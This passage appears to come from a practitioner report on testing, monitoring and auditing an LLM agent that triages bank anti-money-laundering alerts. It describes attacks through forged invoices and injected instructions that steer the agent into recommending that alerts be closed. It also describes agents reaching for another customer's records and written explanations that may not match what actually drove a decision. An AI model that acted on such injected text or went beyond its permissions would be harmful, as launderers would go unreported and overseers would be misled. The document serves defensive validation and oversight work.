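The MAS review from 2024 notes that suppliers may refuse to reveal their training data or methods. Banks were responding with "compensatory testing", which means testing the supplier's model on many datasets and scenarios to make up for what they can't inspect. That can reveal how the model behaves on those cases, but not why, so the bank should also require the following before it signs:

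- the exact model version and release date, and notice before either company changes it
- the supplier's own test results by type of case, including failures
- a test environment with complete logs of tool calls and retrieved text
- permission to run adversarial tests and to share the results with supervisors
- the right to audit, or a recent report from an independent tester

Logs are the hardest part to add later. The AI Verify Foundation concluded from the FinMate work that developers need to build in traceability from the start.

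Outside testers can help banks that lack the skills to test an agent themselves. Participants in the Singapore pilot asked for accreditation of testers and for common standards on what to test and how, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025). In October 2026 the foundation accredited its first five firms, including Resaro and PwC Singapore. AsiaOne reports that the accreditation lasts a year and covers specific skills. A bank should therefore check that a firm's accreditation covers testing agents against manipulation.

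### A trial alongside the analysts

In a shadow trial, the agent investigates live alerts, but its output has no effect. Analysts decide on the same alerts without seeing the agent's recommendations. The trial exposes problems that a prepared test set may lack, such as slow databases, unreadable attachments and new payment types.

A second person should review every alert on which the analyst and the agent disagree. They should also review a sample of the alerts on which the two agree, because an alert that both wrongly closed would otherwise count as a success.

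At a bank with 100,000 alerts a year, 5% of them suspicious, a month's trial would include about 400 suspicious alerts. A small bank with 200 alerts a month would have about ten suspicious ones a month, and would need two and a half years to reach 299. It could use results from other banks with the same product if their customers and settings are similar. Otherwise it should limit the agent to gathering evidence, because the bank would then have a more modest claim to support.

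A shadow trial can't show how launderers will react, since the agent's recommendations don't affect them yet. It also doesn't test whether analysts accept bad advice. To test that, the bank needs a second stage in which a few analysts use the agent on a limited number of alerts, some with deliberately wrong recommendations. The MAS review found banks running similar limited trials, with real data or real users, for selected high-risk uses.

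### Written criteria for launch, restriction or rejection

The bank should write its criteria before anyone sees the results, or the people who want to launch will be tempted to adjust the criteria. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models* advises basing the amount of testing and the thresholds on risk. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* discusses how to decide which scores are good enough. Neither sets a maximum miss rate for alert agents, so the figures below are illustrations for an agent that recommends to an investigator which alerts to close.

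| Evidence | Launch | Restrict | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary suspicious cases | Upper bound below 1%, and no more misses than analysts on the same cases | Bound above 1%, but no more misses than analysts: gather evidence only | More misses than analysts |
| Rare crimes and other languages | Enough cases to meet a stated bound for each group | Too few cases: investigators handle that group | A high miss rate that the bank can't separate from other cases |
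| Matched pairs | No more changes than between repeat runs | False documents change the recommendation: no closure advice on alerts that depend on them | Manipulation works across most types of alert |
| Tools and data | No attempt to go beyond the case | An attempt that permissions blocked: remove tools and retest | Access to another customer's file, or a message without approval |
| Logs | Complete | Gaps in tasks that staff can fully check: allow only those tasks | No record of what the agent read before a recommendation |

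The bank should base its final decision on the agent's worst result, not its average. An agent that opens another customer's file should not launch, even if its miss rate is excellent. The best system in the Torres study missed too many suspicious alerts to pass the first test, but it might still qualify to gather evidence if the bank's analysts did no better.

If a bank has an urgent reason to start using a model before validation ends, the Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance on conventional models suggests telling users about the model's limitations and restricting or closely monitoring its use. The same approach makes sense for an agent, provided that the bank enforces any restrictions through software permissions rather than instructions to the model.

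Validators must have the authority to refuse approval. If a senior manager overrules them, the manager should sign a record of the reasons. The approval should name the exact versions of the model, instructions, tools and search index, because the test results apply only to that combination.

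## Monitoring, changing and auditing the agent in use

A bank's approval of an agent at launch soon goes out of date, because the supplier releases a new model, customers begin trading in new ways, and launderers learn which explanations get an alert closed. US regulators have recently acted against several firms that left faults in their monitoring unfixed for years, and these cases are a useful guide to what a bank should watch.

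### Recent enforcement cases

The case closest to an alert agent is Community Federal Savings Bank in New York, which used software to sort its alerts. According to the OCC's *Consent Order* of April 2026, flaws in the software's logic, data and method led it to close alerts that needed further review, and it closed "a very high percentage" of all alerts. The OCC objected to the mistaken closures. A high closure rate isn't a fault in itself, since most alerts are false alarms.

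The OCC ordered the bank to hire an independent consultant to search its past activity for anything suspicious that the bank should have reported (a "look-back"). Outside consultants must also assess the whole compliance programme, and the bank must improve its independent testing. The OCC imposed no fine, and the bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

In December 2024 the OCC issued a similar order to Bank of America after finding fault with the thresholds the bank used to decide which alerts to investigate. The order required an independent assessment and a review of past activity but imposed no fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *BofA Reaches Anti-Money-Laundering Consent Agreement With OCC* (2024). The bank then completed few of the significant steps, and in October 2026 the OCC fined it a record $750 million, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty*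 (2026).

FinCEN's penalty was $1.2 billion, which includes the OCC's $750 million. In FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), the bank admitted wilful violations, a term that in civil cases covers reckless disregard as well as intent. The bank had failed to report more than $5 billion in suspicious transactions on time, according to *Bank of America Hit With Over $1.96 Billion* (2026).

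The third case also involved customer checks. In 2026 FinCEN fined UBS's American brokerage $125 million, partly because the brokerage had not fixed monitoring faults identified in a 2018 order. For four years the brokerage failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency transfers worth over $10.5 billion, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier. Another law firm, Troutman, reports that it also failed to act on negative news about high-risk customers, which contributed to hundreds of late reports. The remedy includes an independent review of the brokerage's anti-money-laundering controls.

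None of these cases appears to have involved a generative agent, though the OCC does not name the technology behind Community Federal's software. An agent could fail in the same ways, by closing too many alerts or by finding a damaging article that nobody acts on.

### What to measure

The bank needs daily measures to catch sudden faults and quarterly ones to catch misses that take time to confirm. Each measure needs a named owner with the power to act.

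| Measure | How often | What a change could mean | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure and escalation rates by type of customer and alert | Daily | More closures: a changed model, or customers who have found an explanation that works. More escalations: missing data, or more crime | The investigations manager pauses closures for that group, and validators look for the cause |
| Unusual tool calls, such as a request for another customer's file | Daily | An injected instruction, or a legitimate need that the approved queries don't cover | Security staff, the same day |
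| Failed searches and unreadable pages | Daily | A supplier's outage, a blocked website, or removed articles | Engineers repair the search, and investigators recheck the affected cases |
| Citations that don't support the claim | Daily by software, quarterly by people | A faulty instruction, a damaged search index or a weaker model | The agent's developers, who tell the validators |
| Reviewer overrides | Daily in total, quarterly by reviewer | More: worse recommendations. Fewer: better ones, or reviewers who have stopped checking | The investigations manager |
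| Known test cases that the agent misses | Daily for serious cases, quarterly in total | A weaker agent, or a type of manipulation that now works | Validators, who can restrict the agent |
| Misses found by sampling closed alerts | Quarterly | Faults that the test cases don't cover | The compliance officer, who decides whether to order a look-back |
| Outside inquiries about customers whose alerts the bank closed | Quarterly | Crimes that other people noticed first | The compliance officer |

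The last measure comes from the Bank of America case. Akiva reports in *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* that Treasury investigators found the bank relied heavily on police inquiries and warnings from other banks to find suspicious activity. If an inquiry concerns a customer whose alert was closed, a bank's investigators should reopen the alert and check it, though the inquiry doesn't prove the closure was wrong.

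Rates for the whole bank are too coarse to show a change in one small group of customers. A bank with 100,000 alerts a year receives about 8,300 a month, and the agent in the earlier example closes 76.1% of them. Suppose small importers account for 400 of the monthly alerts and the agent normally closes 240 of these. If it closes 320 one month, closures in that group have risen by a third, but the overall rate has risen only from 76.1% to 77.1%.

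Dividing the alerts into groups creates more false warnings. If a bank watches 100 groups, and chance alone pushes each one past its limit on 1% of days, staff will get about one false warning a day. The bank can set a wide limit that automatically stops closures and a narrower one that only prompts a review. It should compare each group's current rate with the rate at launch as well as last week's, because a launderer who adds a few cases at a time may never cause a sudden jump.

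Known test cases are invented alerts that the bank adds to the live queue. The software must hide their labels from the agent and the reviewers, block any customer message or official report about them, and leave them out of the bank's statistics. Some should contain forged documents or injected instructions.

Suppose the agent missed 2% of such cases at launch and the bank adds 100 each quarter. Four misses in a quarter would be weak evidence of a problem, because an unchanged agent would miss at least four about 14% of the time. It would miss eight or more only about once in 1,000 quarters, so after eight misses the bank should stop the agent from closing alerts until validators find the cause. The bank should act the same day on even a single attempt to open another customer's file.

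### Sampling closed alerts

Test cases can only cover the types of laundering the bank has thought of. To find other types the agent has missed, investigators have to review real cases it closed, without seeing its reasoning.

The agent in the example wrongly closes 100 alerts out of 76,100. If investigators draw *n* closures at random, the chance that the sample contains none of the 100 is approximately:

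(1 − 100/76,100)^*n*

| Closures reviewed | Chance of finding no misses | Work at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88% | 50 hours |
| 500 | 52% | 250 hours |
| 1,000 | 27% | 500 hours |
| 2,280 | 5% | 1,140 hours |

A sample of 500 with no misses is therefore weak evidence that the agent is working well, because it would occur slightly more than half the time even if the agent had let 100 suspicious cases through. A sample of about 2,280 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those cases. Reviewing that many would take less than 6% of the 20,050 hours that the bank's 20 investigators have left after handling the escalated alerts.

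The calculation assumes that investigators recognise every miss they see. If they recognise only 60%, they need about 3,800 reviews for the same chance. The estimate of total misses is also rough. Three misses in a sample of 2,280 suggest about 100 among all the closures, but the true number could plausibly be between about 20 and 290.

Risk-based sampling finds misses with less work. Suppose 5,000 of the closures involved either large sums that left the account quickly or an explanation that relied on the customer's own documents, and that 60 of the 100 misses were among them. A random sample of 500 from this group would include six misses on average and almost certainly at least one. But the bank would learn nothing about the other 40 misses, and a launderer who learned the selection criteria could avoid meeting them.

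The bank needs the random sample to estimate how many alerts the agent misses and to give every closure some chance of review. It needs the risk-based sample to find the most harmful misses quickly. It should report the two results separately, because a combined figure would exaggerate the overall miss rate.

Sampling is also useless if the bank ignores the results. Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage, investigated only groups of alerts with a risk score of at least 20. Its own analyses had shown by April 2020 that some groups scoring below 20 should be reported, but it kept the threshold until December 2023, according to InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* (2026). The firm paid the $7.5 million fine without admitting or denying wrongdoing. After lowering the threshold, it reviewed groups it had never investigated and filed numerous reports.

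A bank can guard against this by deciding in advance how it will respond to a miss. For example, it might search for similar cases within five working days of a single miss, and automatically stop the agent from closing that type of alert after several misses of the same type.

### Controlling changes

A change that looks minor to an engineer can alter the agent's decisions. For example, if someone edits the instructions to require shorter summaries, the agent may start leaving out the evidence against closing an alert.

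| What changes | What could go wrong | What to test first |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The agent judges the same facts differently or resists manipulation less well | The full test set, including matched pairs and repeat runs |
| Instructions | The agent omits evidence or escalates less often | The same |
| Search provider | Damaging articles disappear, or more stories about namesakes appear | Live searches for people with known news coverage |
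| Tool or data field | Payments go missing, or the agent gains access to more records | Permissions, and cases that depend on the tool |
| The bank's customers or products | Old limits and test cases no longer fit | New cases from that business |

The last row is easy to forget because none of the agent's software has changed. The OCC found that Community Federal had not adjusted its alert thresholds as its payments business grew. *Community Banks Order Signals Fintech Partnership Scrutiny* (2026), from the law firm Bradley, advises banks to validate models and test thresholds regularly, particularly when they add products or customers.

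The bank should run an exact, dated version of the model instead of whichever version the supplier calls the latest. Software can compare the version named in each response with the approved one and send the alert to an investigator if they differ. A supplier may still change its service without changing the version name, so the bank should also run a small fixed set of test cases every day.

Before a change, validators should run the old and new versions on the same saved cases and examine every decision that differs. If 30 of 1,000 decisions change from "escalate" to "close" and another 30 change the other way, the closure rate stays the same, but validators have 60 changed decisions to explain.

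*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes two ways to repeat a case. In a live rerun, the agent calls its tools again, so a different answer may come from changed data. In a controlled replay, software returns saved tool results, so the test isolates the agent. A bank changing the model should start with a controlled replay, while a bank changing its search provider has to use live searches. A new model may also make a request that the old one never made, for which there is no saved result. The test software should record that request as unanswered rather than supply a result from another query.

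Khatchadourian compared repeated runs on 50 invented compliance alerts. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, gave the same decision in all three runs on 82% of the alerts, but called the same tools in the same order on only 44%. A small model, Qwen 2.5 7B, repeated both its decision and its sequence of tool calls in all eight runs on every alert. A model can repeat a wrong decision, so these figures are no reason to prefer the small model. But they do mean that validators should measure how much the old version varies between runs before attributing a difference to the new one.

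The old and new versions also have to be run the same number of times. If an agent gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, three runs will all agree 73% of the time, but eight runs will all agree only 43% of the time. A bank that ran the old version three times and the new one eight times could mistake the lower agreement rate for a loss of consistency.

After the tests, the new version can go through a shadow trial, then handle a small share of alerts. The bank should keep the old version ready and name a person who can restore it at any hour. Restoring it doesn't correct the new version's decisions, so investigators also need a list of every alert the new version closed. If the supplier has withdrawn the old model, or if the old model has the same weakness, the bank has to have people review the alerts instead.

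US examiners have begun asking whether banks can shut down their AI systems and what they would do if the systems failed, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. For the bank in the example, the answer depends on how many investigators it has kept:

| Investigators | Alerts they can investigate each week | Alerts that arrive each week | Backlog after four weeks |
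|---|---|---|---|
| 20, the original team | About 1,230 | About 1,920 | About 2,800 |
| 8, enough for escalated alerts only | About 490 | About 1,920 | About 5,700 |

Neither team can keep up, so the bank needs a written order of priority, starting with large sums leaving quickly. It also needs overtime or outside investigators it can call on. It should practise by switching the agent off for a day, because investigators who have only read summaries for a year may have forgotten where the original records are.

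### When someone may have manipulated the agent

Suppose an investigator discovers that an invoice from Brackwater is forged, and that the agent relied on a similar invoice when it recommended closing an earlier alert. The bank should respond in this order:

1. **Contain the damage.** Software stops the agent from closing alerts, or recommending closure, where the explanation depends on a customer's documents. If the agent may have reached other customers' records or sent messages, the bank switches it off completely and cancels its access. Staff save the logs and original files before anyone repairs anything. They tell Brackwater nothing about the discovery.
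2. **Find similar cases.** Ordinary software searches the stored files for the same wording, invoice layout, payers and contact details. The agent shouldn't do this search, because the material that misled it once could mislead it again.
3. **Reopen closed alerts.** Investigators review each one blind. They also check open cases, customer risk ratings and any other decision that relied on the same documents.
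4. **Decide which reports to file.** The compliance officer reviews each suspicious case and files without waiting for the whole search to finish.
5. **Repair and retest.** Developers fix the weakness, and validators test new variations of the attack as well as the original. Staff correct the case records so that the wrong closures don't become training data or examples for the agent.

The search has to be precise because there are too many alerts to reinvestigate them all. If the weakness existed for three months, the agent closed about 19,000 alerts in that time. Reinvestigating each one for 30 minutes would take about 9,500 hours, or almost six people working full-time for a year. Investigators should start with the closest matches, then check a random sample of the rest. If the sample contains further misses, they should widen the search.

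The 30-day deadline for a report generally starts when an American bank first detects facts that may justify one, and the agent may have read those facts months before any employee did. It is risky for a bank to argue that it detected them only when an investigator reopened the case. As FinCEN explains in the Bank of America order, the duty to report covers transactions that a bank "has reason to suspect", as well as those it does suspect. The bank should get legal advice, file promptly, and record when the agent read each fact, when a person first did, and why the report is late.

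The OCC order against Community Federal is a good template for the final account of such a review. It requires the consultant to list what it examined, which cases need more investigation, which new reports it recommends and which old ones need correcting. The account must also include the bank's reasons for rejecting any recommendation. A bank that keeps such a record voluntarily will find it easier to defend its decisions later.

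### Records for reconstructing a decision

An auditor may examine Brackwater's alert two years after the agent recommended closing it. By then the web pages may have changed and the supplier may have withdrawn the model. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) notes that financial firms may have to reproduce a decision for examiners months or years later. An exact rerun may be impossible, so the auditor has to be able to review the decision from the saved record alone.

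| What to keep | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|
| Every input exactly as the agent read it, with its origin | Whether text was hidden, missing or under the customer's control |
| Versions and settings of the model, instructions, tools and search index | Whether the bank had approved this combination |
| Every tool call, with its exact request, result, time and any error or retry | What the agent looked for and what it never saw |
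| The source of each claim, with the page or a saved copy | Whether the evidence supports the claim |
| The agent's full output, and the fields that software took from it | Whether the software recorded the agent's answer correctly |
| The reviewer's name, decision and reasons, and which records they opened and for how long | Whether a person really checked the case |

References can replace repeated copies of the same file.

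Khatchadourian's logs had two faults that a bank should avoid. When the software couldn't find a valid decision in an agent's answer on a compliance alert, it recorded "investigate", and nobody could later tell these entries from decisions the agent had made. In some other records, the software replaced the tool results with empty lists. A bank should record "no valid answer" as a separate outcome and store the log where neither the agent nor its developers can alter it.

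The auditor also needs to treat the agent's written explanation with caution. A language model writes its reasons the same way it writes any other text, by producing words that fit what came before, so they may not describe the calculations that led to its recommendation. If an injected instruction caused the agent to recommend closing Brackwater's alert, the agent might still cite the engine invoice as its reason, and the explanation would look sensible.

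The tool log is better evidence of what the agent did, but it doesn't show why either. In one of Khatchadourian's tests, an agent examined the same trade record, which had a negative price, in three runs and decided to quarantine it each time. It also called a tool to alert a person in the first run but not in the other two. An auditor who saw only the decisions would think the three runs were the same. Even with the logs, the auditor couldn't tell why the agent called the tool only once.

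If the model is still available, counterfactual checks can help show whether a piece of evidence, such as an invoice, affected the decision. If the agent still recommends closure in repeated runs without the invoice, the invoice probably wasn't necessary. These runs are evidence of how the agent tends to behave, but they can't prove what happened in the original run. The bank should therefore justify a closure by the evidence in the file and a reviewer's own reasons, which an auditor can assess without knowing what happened inside the model.

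### What internal audit should test

The OCC criticised the auditors in two of these cases. At Community Federal, the internal auditor missed weaknesses in the programme and failed to test high-risk areas effectively. At Bank of America, the audit function missed long-standing problems that examiners later found.

Auditors of an alert agent should select the closed alerts to review themselves, because the investigations team may leave out awkward ones. For each alert, they should try to reconstruct the decision from the record, then arrange a blind review of the case. They should also use a test copy of the system to attempt a few actions the agent isn't allowed to take, and check that the software blocks them. This work can contribute to the independent testing that US law requires and to the evidence behind a Part 504 certification in New York.

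Auditors should compare the bank's list of approved changes with the versions in the logs. If the logs contain a version that nobody approved, the bank may have relied on an untested agent. Auditors should also check whether investigators had enough time to do the reviews they signed, since a reviewer who approved 200 closures in an hour spent an average of 18 seconds on each.

Finally, auditors should follow up on old warnings. Merrill's own analyses revealed its misses more than three years before the threshold changed, and the OCC found that Bank of America had known for years that it was failing to escalate suspicious activity. For every limit the agent crossed in the past year, an auditor can check who received the warning, what they did and when. If a serious warning is still open after its deadline, the auditor should report it to the board, which can bar the agent from closing alerts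 until someone fixes the fault.
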